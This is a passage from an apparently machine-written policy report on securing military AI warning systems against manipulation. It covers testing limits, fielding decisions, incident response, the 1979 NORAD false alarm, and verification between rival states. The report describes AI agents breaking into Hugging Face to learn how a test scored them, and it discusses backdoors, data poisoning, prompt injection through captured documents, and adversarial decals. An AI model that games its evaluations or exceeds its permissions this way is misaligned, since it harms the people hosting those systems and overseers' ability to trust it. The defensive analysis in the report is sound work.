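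Both calculations assume independent trials. If the 300 scenes are 30 places, each photographed in ten kinds of light, the monitor may get all ten pictures of a place right or all ten wrong. The test then contains closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and with 30 the upper bound rises to 9.5%. An attacker has the same problem, since a hundred nearly identical attacks may all fail for the same reason.

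### Why random trials cannot bound a choosing adversary

The 1% figure applies only to scenes that arise in the same way as those in the test, but an attacker looks for scenes that cause errors.

Suppose the monitor could receive a million different inputs, and 100 of them make it falsely report launch preparations. A random input causes this error 0.01% of the time, so the monitor has a 97% chance of passing 300 random trials (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). An attacker who finds one of those 100 inputs can use it at any time. If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, the attack succeeds every time, even though the 1% bound was correct.

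In this example, 30,000 random trials would probably reveal at least one bad input. More random trials would do little to reveal a backdoor, though, because random inputs would almost never contain its trigger.

Red-teaming is better at finding such weaknesses because the testers also search for them. But a failed search does not give a probability that the system is safe. If ten independent teams attack the monitor and all fail, the formula above shows only that, with 95% confidence, no more than about 26% of teams with similar skills, time and access would succeed. A foreign intelligence service may have more of all three, in which case this bound would not apply to it.

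Comparing two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because two teams with similar training tend to find the same easy weaknesses.

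A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, as randomised smoothing does for small changes to an image. For most dangerous outputs that no such proof covers, preventing them from having any effect is safer than relying on a test. If the monitor has no connection to the alert system, nobody has to estimate how often an attacker could make the monitor raise an alert directly.

### The decision to field

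The approving official has four main choices, and can combine the middle two.

| Decision | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Field the system without special limits | Staff can easily reverse its errors, or it has withstood well-informed attackers and clearly outperforms the current method | Staff may later use it for tasks that nobody tested |
| Restrict it to certain places, tasks or alert levels | The tests covered those conditions, and software can block other uses | The force loses some of the benefit, and users may press for wider access |
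| Require a human check | In realistic tests, checkers caught most planted errors in the time available | The check is weak if people are rushed or see only the evidence that the system selected |
| Refuse approval | One successful attack could cause irreversible harm, and nothing independent would catch it | The force keeps the weaknesses of its current method, and staff may turn to unapproved tools |

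Suppose that a red team with full knowledge of the monitor produced a false report of departing launchers within two days, while a team of outsiders tried for six weeks and failed. Suppose also that watch teams caught 90% of false reports when they had an hour to check them, but only 40% when they had ten minutes. The official could approve the monitor for daily reports, with an hour for checking, but not for rapid crisis warning. An average of the two catch rates would not have shown why these uses should be treated differently.

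The official should compare the monitor with the method it would replace. If analysts working without it miss real departures more often, refusing approval could also lead to a dangerous mistake. Staff may still use AI even if approval is refused. In section 1512, the US Congress asked for an assessment of the risks from unauthorised AI software as well as authorised tools.

Courtney proposes matching the length of the review to the risk. Chatbots and tools that summarise documents would need a 72-hour automated check. Intelligence aids already certified by one service would need a 15-day review by another, and targeting systems would need a full case supported by test evidence. Testers could then spend more time on dangerous systems. However, a chatbot was the source of the false report about the Chinese ship, and a summary can influence a decision to raise an alert. The categories should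 therefore depend on who acts on the output, not on what the product is called. A chatbot that drafts leave requests could go through in 72 hours, but the same chatbot would need a slower review before analysts used it to identify weapons cargo.

Under the January strategy, the Pentagon's chief AI office tracks how quickly projects deploy AI and ranks a wider group of AI efforts by speed and impact. If officials' careers depend on those rankings, they have a reason to accept weak evidence. A force could reduce this pressure by giving the final decision on warning and alert systems to someone outside the programme and recording that person's reasons.

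### When a "secure" label leads commanders to delegate more

Certification could make a system more dangerous if commanders take it as a reason to check less carefully. In the earlier example, the system produced ten dangerous false outputs a year and checkers missed 10% of them, so people acted on one. If security work cuts the false outputs to six and the checkers stay as careful as before, people act on 0.6 a year. If the checkers relax because the system is certified, and miss 20%, people act on 1.2. With six false outputs a year, any miss rate above about 17% leaves people acting on more of them than before the security work.

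Commanders may also give the system new tasks. Admiral Frank Bradley leads US Special Operations Command, where the false report about the Chinese ship began. He told a conference that he could imagine AI choosing targets in the future if people were confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", as the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports. A security certificate could give people unjustified confidence, because a system that withstands tampering may still choose the wrong target.

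The main reply to this worry is that the approval can include limits on use. A certificate for the launcher monitor could cover only daily reports from one region, require two analysts to check any report of launchers leaving, and expire when the model changes. It could also list the attacks that testers did not try. Where possible, software should enforce the limits, because officers in a crisis are unlikely to reread a certificate. For example, if the monitor cannot write to the targeting database, nobody can delegate targeting to it just by changing how they use it.

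Testers can measure how much the label affects people by telling half of the watch teams that the monitor has passed a security review, telling the others nothing, and comparing how many planted errors each group misses. If the difference is large, the force could word the certificate more narrowly or keep planting false reports after approval so that checkers stay alert.

Limits set by the armed forces matter more now because suppliers are losing the power to set their own. The January strategy required the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The Associated Press reported that when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans, Hegseth replied that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The resulting dispute went to court.

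The Pentagon can also relax its own limits, especially if the waiver board treats them as obstacles. Limits that Congress had written into law would be harder to remove. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would require ways for operators to intervene in autonomous systems or shut them down, and would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

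## Detecting a compromise and responding during a crisis

Suppose the launcher monitor passed its tests and has been in use for six months. During a border crisis, it starts reporting that a rival's missile launchers have left their base, and an analyst thinks the reports look odd. The watch team should take six steps in this order.

1. Notice the odd behaviour and write down when it began.
2. Preserve the logs, including the monitor's inputs, its outputs and the version of the model that produced them.
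3. Isolate the monitor, so that its reports no longer reach other people or software.
4. Switch to a method that shares neither its data nor its model.
5. Warn everyone who received its reports.
6. Ask who or what was responsible.

The team considers blame last because the other steps would be the same after an attack, a faulty update or bad weather. Saltini's proposal to return to manual control likewise applies to anomalies in general.

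### What to monitor

A force can watch for changes in the monitor's inputs, reports and attempted actions. Most warning signs could have either an innocent or a hostile cause.

| Sign | A possible attack | An ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of departing launchers suddenly double | Someone is feeding it forged images | The rival is holding an exercise |
| Confidence scores fall | The rival has covered its launchers with adversarial patterns | Snow has fallen on the base |
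| Answers to stored test images change | Someone has altered the model file | Engineers have installed an update |
| The monitor opens files it does not normally use | It is following a planted instruction | A user has given it a new task |
| Its reports disagree with radar | Someone is deceiving one of the two | A clock or map is out of alignment |

Suppose an automatic check runs every hour and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. An 18-day crisis contains 432 checks, so the team should expect about 4.3 false alarms. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of one attack during the crisis, and that the check would catch it 80% of the time. The expected number of true alarms is 0.4, so the share of alarms that come from an attack is

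0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 4.3) ≈ 8.5%.

Even if an attack were that likely, about eleven alarms in twelve would come from ordinary faults. Unusual events in a crisis would probably raise the false-alarm rate further. One alarm justifies using another method for an hour, but it is very weak evidence for accusing a rival.

A well-made attack may trigger no alarm. A backdoor may stay inactive until the attacker needs a single false report. If someone poisoned the model before delivery, the force will be comparing its later behaviour with a baseline that was already compromised. A false report that three launchers have left also looks exactly like the reports the monitor was built to produce. Of the signs in the table, only disagreement with another source is likely to expose such a report, and only if the attacker has not deceived that source too.

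The US House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would add at least three weapon platforms to an existing demonstration of near-real-time monitoring and have the Pentagon try connecting the results to command and logistics systems. This could alert commanders sooner, but it would also send them more false alarms.

### Preserving logs and isolating the system

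Staff who suspect a fault often restart the machine, which can erase the evidence of what went wrong. The monitor should therefore continuously copy its logs to a store where it cannot alter them. Staff can then stop a false report without first having to save the evidence.

For the launcher monitor, the logs should include the original images and documents, any instructions the software added, the model's version and a list of everyone who received its reports. The list is easy to forget because it does not help engineers find the fault, but the team needs it to tell who may be about to act on a false report.

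The team can isolate the monitor without turning it off by cutting its connections to other systems and leaving it running on a separate screen, where its reports count as unconfirmed. Keeping it on matters because an attacker may set off alarms on purpose so that the force shuts down a working warning system just before a real attack. If the isolated monitor reports another departure, analysts can look for the launchers directly.

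The team may also have to isolate other systems that use the same model or data, because if the cause is an attack, the attacker may be able to repeat it there. It makes sense to assume an attack when deciding what to protect, since a wrong guess would mean only some lost service, but the same assumption is dangerous when deciding whether to retaliate.

### How other sensors exposed the 1979 false alarm

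On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on live American warning screens. This false alarm is the best-documented example of a fallback that worked. The main primary source is *NORAD False Alarm* by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), a set of White House papers that includes a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter.

Brown wrote that someone had accidentally introduced a test scenario into the missile-warning display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The system automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's operators could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for a mass missile raid. Meanwhile, an officer at the Pentagon's command centre called a conference to assess the threat.

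Within 60 seconds, officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the display did not match the sensor data. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and warning satellites were working normally and had detected none. The conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes and did not call the higher-level meeting that would have included the president.

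These checks worked because data from the satellites and radars reached the officials directly as well as through NORAD's computer. If the data had come only through that computer, the officials might have had nothing to check it against.

Accounts differ on how far the response went. Brown acknowledged that air-defence fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but wrote that no nuclear forces raised their alert level. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives the time as eight minutes and says NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown had access to the official reports soon after the event, but he also wanted to reassure people. His memorandum ends with points to stress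 if Congress, the media or allies asked questions.

Circumstances also helped. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, tensions with the Soviet Union were low at the time, which led to some scepticism from the start. Nobody had designed the false attack to deceive, and working sensors could hardly have missed a real attack of that size. An attacker might instead fake a few launches from a place the radars cover poorly.

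Brown told Carter that a recurrence was now impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. But false warnings appeared again on 3 and 6 June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines on 6 June. The National Security Archive's overview attributes some of the false warnings of those years to worn-out computer chips, which the new rule could not have prevented. In a later memorandum, quoted by TIME, Brown accepted that the automated parts of the system might mislead people "from time to time". He relied on people to prevent any irreversible action.

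### What a modern fallback must keep

The 1979 officials had independent data, the training to understand it and a few minutes to use it, and AI could take away any of these.

The watch team has no independent data if designers send every sensor's readings through one model and show the team only its conclusion. The team using the launcher monitor needs a way to see the original satellite images without going through the monitor, and at least one source, such as radar, that the monitor does not process. A second AI system could also be a fallback if it used a different model and different data. An older version of the same monitor would not be enough, because it may have learned from the same poisoned images.

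Analysts may lose the skill to count launchers by eye if the monitor does it for them every day. One remedy is to run some shifts without the monitor, perhaps one in ten, and record how many launchers the analysts find. The force will then know how well its analysts count unaided before it has to rely on them, and may discover that it no longer has enough trained analysts to cover a long crisis.

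Time is the hardest of the three to protect. Suppose commanders must decide within 30 minutes of a warning. The watch team needs 5 minutes to notice that something is wrong, 10 to call in analysts and open the original images, and 20 to examine them. The fallback then takes 35 minutes, which is too long even if every step works. Keeping two analysts on duty with the images already open might cut the 10 minutes to 2 and the total to 27. But if commanders come to expect decisions within 15 minutes because the monitor is so fast, 27 minutes will also be too slow.

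The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would make some of this compulsory. Before the Pentagon could deploy AI for a "high-consequence" use, such as lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm that the system had fallback procedures, adequate logs and continuous monitoring. The person accountable for the system would need the "authority and practical ability" to stop it. The word "practical" matters because an officer who is allowed to switch off the monitor but has nothing to replace it will hesitate to do so. The bill does not require the fallback to use separate data.

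### Warning the people who received false reports

A correction has to reach every recipient of the false report, preferably by the same route. In 1979 the recipients would have included command centres in three countries. Today they would also include other software, which may have stored the report or merged it into an assessment. If each report carries an identification number, engineers can search other systems for that number and withdraw anything that depends on the report.

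The message should state only what the team knows. For example, it might read: "Launcher monitor unreliable since 01:40. Cause unknown. Do not act on its reports without confirmation." If the team wrote that the monitor was under attack, recipients might treat a guess about the cause as intelligence.

The team should also ask what recipients did after they read the report. Someone may have moved aircraft or put a unit on alert, and a rival may have seen this. In 1979, the Soviet leadership heard about the false alarm and complained to Washington, according to the National Security Archive. A government that has visibly reacted to a false report may therefore want to explain its actions to its rival, for instance over a hotline.

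### Two mistakes that a crisis makes more likely

A watch team under pressure may believe a manipulated report, for example that launchers have left, and recommend an alert. It may also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Training people to be suspicious of their systems reduces the first mistake but may make the second more common.

Suppose a faulty update makes the launcher monitor go blank. The team knows that a rival planning a surprise attack would want to blind it, so the team reports a cyberattack. In response, the government disperses its bombers and disables part of the rival's military network. The rival has done nothing, so this looks to it like the start of an unprovoked war. If the network also carries the rival's nuclear communications, the rival may fear for its nuclear forces as well. The software fault would have caused accidental escalation, and the retaliation would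 have caused inadvertent escalation.

Reasonable people could make either mistake. The loss of a sensor might be a sign of an attack, and if a real attack is coming, waiting for a full investigation could be disastrous. The procedure therefore restores a view of the launchers before anyone tries to explain the failure. If other sources show the launchers in their usual places, commanders can take their time investigating. If the launchers are moving, commanders have a reason to act regardless of who broke the monitor.

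Investigators should first look for causes on their own side, because these checks are quick. They can ask whether anyone installed an update, whether an exercise is running and whether other units with the same version have the same problem. A "no" to all three makes an attack more likely but does not identify the attacker. A third state may have arranged the evidence to point at the rival.

### How long attribution took at Hugging Face

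The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026 shows how long it can take to find a culprit. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that its own agents were the likely source.

It took longer to explain why the intrusion happened. On 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how a test was scoring them. Anyone who had assumed a hostile motive at the time of the disclosure would have had to wait until then for this explanation.

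A military investigation could be faster, because intelligence agencies may already be watching the likely attackers. It could also be slower. OpenAI could examine records of its own agents, but a government cannot expect a rival to hand over its logs during a crisis, and might not believe them if it did. One incident between two American companies cannot establish a typical delay, but it shows that identifying the source of an intrusion can take a week, whereas the officials of 1979 had to judge their warning in minutes.

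The case also shows why finding the source of an intrusion may not establish intent. If investigators had traced a similar intrusion into a military network to servers in a rival country, they would still not have known whether that country's government had ordered it. The servers might have belonged to a company whose agents had exceeded their permissions.

### A reporting programme for the Pentagon

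After the immediate danger has passed, other units need to learn what went wrong because they may use the same model. Section 1501 of the House's fiscal 2027 defence bill would create a single Pentagon programme for reporting, analysing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, calls the programme the first of its kind but says many details are vague.

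Under the House Armed Services Committee's text, an incident includes any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or seriously reduces a mission's performance. It also includes behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm but did not. Staff would therefore have to report near misses, probably including the false report about the Chinese ship. They could report an incident without showing that anyone had attacked the system, which should discourage hasty accusations.

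The text would require "prompt" reporting to a designated official, who would decide whether each case needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. The programme would need a way to obtain logs and model information in time to be useful. In department-wide cases, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued using the system. This rule would protect other units from a known fault, but it could give officials a reason to classify a serious problem as local if they had no adequate fallback.

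People may hide mistakes if reporting them could end their careers. The text would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors from retaliation for reporting in good faith. Congress would receive an annual unclassified report on trends from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary.

The word "prompt" sets no deadline. Gillibrand's separate bill would give the companies that supply the most advanced models 72 hours after discovery to report poisoned data, stolen model weights or a compromised supply chain, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying new behaviour by a model. The U.S. Senate bill lists six recipients within the government, including Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI security centre, but not the commands that use the model, although the Secretary of Defense could add them. Even then, 72 hours is too slow for a watch team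 in a crisis, so contracts for warning systems should require suppliers to call the team directly as soon as they suspect a problem.

### The programme's fate in Congress

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not agreed on a final defence act for fiscal 2027, so the reporting programme was not yet law. The House passed its version, including the programme, on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Lee's (2026) *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* gives it as 216 to 212.

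Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version a week earlier, mainly over the war with Iran and the size of the budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* highlights technology measures in that version, including a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, but mentions no incident-reporting programme like the House's. If the full text has none either, the House programme will survive only if the House's negotiators insist on it or the Senate's accept it.

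Staff from the two chambers began reconciling the bills in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecast no vote before December and described an act as still likely, though without many of the House's more partisan provisions. It did not list the reporting programme among the major disputes. Negotiations were continuing on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*), and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after the Thanksgiving break that the committees' leaders were still working on the final text.

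## What rival states can disclose or agree about AI security

If Congress creates the incident-reporting programme, American units will be able to warn one another about a compromised model. But a rival government will still see only the aircraft that take off after a false warning, and will have to guess why. A government can influence that guess only by telling its rival something about its own AI or by reaching an agreement with that rival.

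Wehsener and colleagues drew up scales of possible confidence-building measures for AI and nuclear weapons. Most scales range from a statement by one official to an agreement among many states, so a government can often begin alone. The table covers six options, starting with the least demanding.

| Option | What the rival learns | What the discloser risks | Can the rival check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
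| Publish a security policy | Which threats the force takes seriously | An omission may point to a gap | It can see the policy, but rarely whether anyone follows it |
| Publish test standards | What a system must pass before use | The rival may prepare attacks that the tests leave out | Partly, if observers may watch a test |
| Share general classes of vulnerability | Which kinds of attack worry the force | The rival may try them on systems that nobody has fixed | It can reproduce the weakness, but not see what the discloser held back |
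| Share defensive techniques | How to harden its own models | The rival's weapons may improve | It can test the technique, but not see whether the discloser uses it |
| Exchange incident notices | That a particular movement was a mistake | The rival learns that a warning system is unreliable | Often, by watching what the forces do next |
| Promise not to interfere with nuclear warning and command | Which systems the other side will leave alone | Lost intelligence about the rival's intentions | Hardly at all |

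### Publishing policies and test standards

A published policy might name the threats that a force must guard against and the office responsible. Wehsener and colleagues give the example of an American official announcing that the United States will write internal test standards for nuclear weapon systems and be bound by them. Rivals cannot see whether testers obey such standards, but they may find evidence in published audits, such as the Government Accountability Office's finding that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office was short of staff. The same policy should reassure rivals less if it comes from a state that publishes no audits.

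Publishing a policy can also reveal what it leaves out. The list of threats in the public text of Section 1512 of the US defence act does not mention evasion attacks, such as printed patterns that fool image models. A rival might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the US does little testing of its image models against such patterns, and focus on developing them.

Test standards reveal more, and the risk depends on how detailed they are. In the Institute for Security and Technology's crisis exercise, participants thought common testing tools would let states measure their systems in the same terms. The technical experts believed standards could be open without exposing sensitive methods, while others feared that a rival would learn enough to improve its own systems. An attacker learns almost nothing from a rule that the red team gets the full design and six weeks, but a rule that the detector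 must withstand decals up to one metre across gives the attacker a reason to print a two-metre one. A force can therefore publish its procedures and keep its thresholds and results secret.

Wehsener and colleagues place agreed standards, backed by inspections, at the demanding end of their scale. A state that would not accept inspectors could still invite foreign observers to watch a test of a demonstration system. The observers would see that the testers are competent, but not whether anyone had tested the real systems the same way.

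### Sharing weaknesses and defences

A government might share a class of vulnerability by warning a rival that models can follow instructions hidden in the captured documents they read. It would not name a model or reveal the wording of a successful attack. Much of this information is already public, in catalogues such as NIST's, so the rival would learn mainly that another military considers the problem serious. A warning is more useful when both sides run the same open-source software, because a third party could exploit a flaw in it against either of them.

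Defensive techniques are harder to share safely. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes three ways safety research can also make AI more capable. Some methods serve both purposes directly, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can instil any government's values. Developers can repurpose others. They could, for example, use a test of how well a model assists cyberattacks to train it to do so better. Research into how models work internally has also occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

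This problem is more direct for military systems. A detector that ignores printed decals raises fewer false alarms in peacetime but also finds more of the other side's camouflaged launchers in a war.

RAND argues that a lead of just a few months in AI security could matter, even if China's researchers would discover most of the techniques anyway. This argument is weaker for methods that are already public, such as the tools from DARPA's GARD programme, which anyone can use, including Chinese engineers. The United States could still reveal which defences it has found to work in the field, but it has good military reasons to keep that secret.

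RAND therefore prefers less technical subjects, such as risk-management frameworks, agreed danger thresholds and incident reporting. It notes that all three AI regulations China had in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn from how these rules worked in practice.

### Telling a rival about an incident

A state can send an incident notice to tell a rival that something the rival has seen, or is about to see, resulted from an error. Wehsener and colleagues rank a WhatsApp message from an American ambassador to a counterpart as the least demanding version, and a hotline on which the American president could speak to the Russian and Chinese leaders as the most demanding. There is a precedent from 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems,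 if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

A useful notice can be short: "Six fighters took off at 01:50 after a false warning. They will land by 02:30. No other forces are moving." It does not identify the system or the fault, so an attacker would learn little about how to cause the same failure. But it reveals that a warning system is unreliable, which would be useful to a rival planning an attack. A government might sensibly send such notices only when the rival has probably seen the result of the error.

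Describing movements is also better than describing causes because there may be nobody who can explain the cause. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory point out that states traditionally clear up misunderstandings by discussing evidence until they agree on an explanation. When an AI model fails, its owner may be unable to explain the failure convincingly or guarantee that it won't recur. A rival can confirm by radar that six fighters have landed, but it has no way to check a claim about a model's error.

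A state could abuse the system by deliberately sending a drone across a border and blaming the software. An agreement could discourage this by requiring the owner to withdraw that type of drone from the area until engineers have fixed the fault. The rival could at least see whether the flights had stopped.

### Promising to leave nuclear warning and command alone

The scales of Wehsener and colleagues include a norm against poisoning "safety critical data streams", which is the closest they come to a non-interference pledge. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (Hoffman and Kim, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a broader commitment. The United States would commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and would encourage China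 to take similar precautions. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a related limit in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when each promised not to interfere with the satellites and other means the other used to check compliance.

The negotiators would have to decide what counts as interference. A ban only on altering or disabling systems would be easier to accept because both sides could go on spying. However, a defender who finds an intruder in a warning network may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to copy data or to change it. If the pledge banned all intrusion, any intrusion by the other government would clearly violate it, but each side would give up some of its best evidence of whether the other was preparing to launch.

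Rival states would also have to describe the protected systems. A detailed list would show an enemy which networks matter most, while a vague description would leave it unclear whether conventional networks that also carry nuclear messages are protected. A state could then route a few nuclear messages through its conventional headquarters and claim that the whole building is protected.

Neither side could verify that the other was keeping the pledge, because a network with a well-hidden intruder looks the same as one without. A break-in by a third state could also look like a violation. But a government that had made the pledge would still have a reason to order its intelligence services to stay out of these networks. It should extend that order to its AI agents, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

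### Why proof of security can help an attacker

Evidence that a system is secure often helps attackers. An inspector with a copy of a model's weights can search thoroughly for errors, but can also use the weights to design a pattern that fools the model. Even a list of failed attacks saves an attacker from trying them.

AI systems are harder to inspect than nuclear missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked very similar. They did this by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile, with little disruption to the unit that operated it. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement, one that independent experts could repeat and that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. A file's hash can prove which model a force is using, but it cannot show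 how the model will behave.

A zero-knowledge review, suggested by participants in the crisis exercise, is one partial solution. It proves that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For an image model, it could work as follows.

1. The owner gives the inspectors a hash of the model's file, which ties the owner to that version.
2. Both sides agree on a test, such as 1,000 images of vehicles with printed decals.
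3. The owner runs the test on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that hash achieved the reported score.
4. The inspectors check the proof without ever seeing the weights.

The proof would stop the owner from inventing a score, but it would not show that the model in the owner's drones is the one that was tested. The inspectors would have to check the model's hash on the drones, and few armed forces would let a rival do that. If the owner knew the images in advance, it could train the model to pass. The inspectors could prevent this by keeping the images secret until the owner had handed over the hash, but they would then learn how a real military model responds to attacks they had designed.

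Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Suppose inspectors may repeatedly ask whether a model withstands decals of a given size, and it withstands them up to a certain size but none larger. By halving the range each time, the inspectors could find that limit among 1,024 possible sizes with ten questions. The owner could prevent this by agreeing only to a single test with one overall pass-or-fail result. The inspectors would then learn less that could help them attack, but they would also get less reassurance.

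Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares verifying a model to analyzing malware that stays quiet while analysts study it and acts only when it reaches its target. A model with a backdoor could behave the same way. Its owner might not know about the backdoor, so even an honest government could give a rival a false assurance.

### The proposal for AI arms control

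Fujimoto and Benz want states to move from checking their own military AI to having several parties verify it. States would first agree which components inspectors may see, such as weights, code, training data or logs, with protections for secrets. They would also have to agree which capabilities to prohibit and how to measure them. Until they did, people would have to keep overseeing the systems.

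Fujimoto and Benz also propose monitoring the computing power that each country uses to develop military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Computing power is easier to measure than a model's behaviour. They suspect that it is more closely linked to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. If it holds, countries could base an agreement on limits to computing power, which inspectors could verify.

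For security against manipulation, the hypothesis looks doubtful. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is six operations per parameter for each token. The largest model in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, so it needed about

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

Now take a small ship classifier that needs 10 billion operations to process an image, and three times that to learn from it. Training it on 20,000 images, each shown 100 times, takes

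3 × 10 billion × 2 million = 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

This is less than 1/300,000 of the language model's total. Monitors looking for large amounts of computation would miss the classifier, even if it sent its output to a warning centre. A strict limit might also discourage hardening, because adversarial training needs far more computation than ordinary training.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge several objections. Transparency may expose weaknesses an adversary can use. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification regime, partly because much biological research has both civilian and military uses, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is true, but it does not make inspections more feasible.

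The proposal is most convincing as a research programme, but states could agree on some measures before the research is done. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 without inspecting each other's technology, and incident notices could work in the same way. Help Net Security's conclusion that verification "has to work before any agreement can stand on it" applies better to a promise to limit what a model can do, which would need inspections that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

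### Why states want their rivals' systems to be weak

This assumes that rivals want each other's systems to be secure. But a navy that may have to fight a rival's drones would prefer their classifiers to mistake its warships for fishing boats. If it discovers a pattern that causes this error, it has a strong reason to keep the pattern secret.

States that want to exploit such weaknesses also have a reason to break into each other's networks in peacetime. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies the security dilemma, an older idea from international relations, to hacking. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Buchanan argues that two states that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. According to a Lawfare review's summary of the argument, developing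 offensive cyber weapons requires access to the target's network in advance, and the best defence also requires intrusion, so states break in whenever they can while treating intrusions into their own networks as threatening.

Governments can have defensive reasons for entering rival networks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that doing so can give them warning of an adversary's capabilities and intentions, and sometimes let them disrupt an attack. But the introduction to an extract from Buchanan's book warns that a state that discovers the intruders is unlikely to see them as defensive. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, its leaders' reaction will depend on how much they trust the other state, how critical the network is and how threatening they consider intrusions in general. They would react badly to an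 intruder in a nuclear warning network during a crisis, when trust would be low, the network critical and any intrusion threatening.

AI makes an intruder's purpose harder to judge. If a force finds a spy on the server that holds its training images, it may take weeks to establish whether the spy changed any of them. Meanwhile, it has reason to doubt every report from models trained on those images. Hoffman and Kim write that leaders who discover that an AI system has been compromised may no longer know whether critical capabilities are reliable or would survive an attack, and that they may deliberately escalate if war seems imminent. Spying intended only to read the files and help prevent a war could therefore contribute to starting one.

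The dilemma also blocks a traditional way of checking compliance. Satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos from a safe distance. But a state would probably have to break into a rival's network to see for itself how well the rival protects a warning model, and a non-interference pledge is supposed to prevent such break-ins.

Automated cyber defences may not solve the problem. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* cautions that even the most robust machine-learning defences could have flaws that attackers can exploit. A rival that wants to find those flaws has another reason to break into the network early and study it.

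*The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, an online summary of Buchanan's book, lists some partial remedies. States can improve their basic defences, which makes intruders easier to remove. They can also improve relations, explain how they will respond to intrusions, and disclose "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, so that others can repair them. Such disclosure is a credible sign that a state wants stability, because the state gives up a flaw it could have used as a weapon.

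Disclosing vulnerabilities works better for the ordinary software around an AI model than for the model itself. Removing a weakness the model has learned may require retraining it, so public disclosure could leave every copy exposed for months. Warning a rival state privately would be safer, but the rival would still learn how to attack anyone else who uses the same model.

### How far the shared interest reaches

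Rivals still have a strong common interest in preventing false alarms about a nuclear attack. A rough calculation shows why the argument from common interest is much stronger for nuclear warning systems than for most others.

Let p be the chance of a deliberate war in a given year, and G the advantage that a state would gain in that war from being able to fool its rival's system. Let q be the yearly chance that the same weakness leads to a conflict nobody wanted, and L the loss from that conflict. The state is better off if its rival fixes the weakness when

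q × L > p × G, or q > pG/L.

The table uses invented losses, measured against a military advantage of 1.

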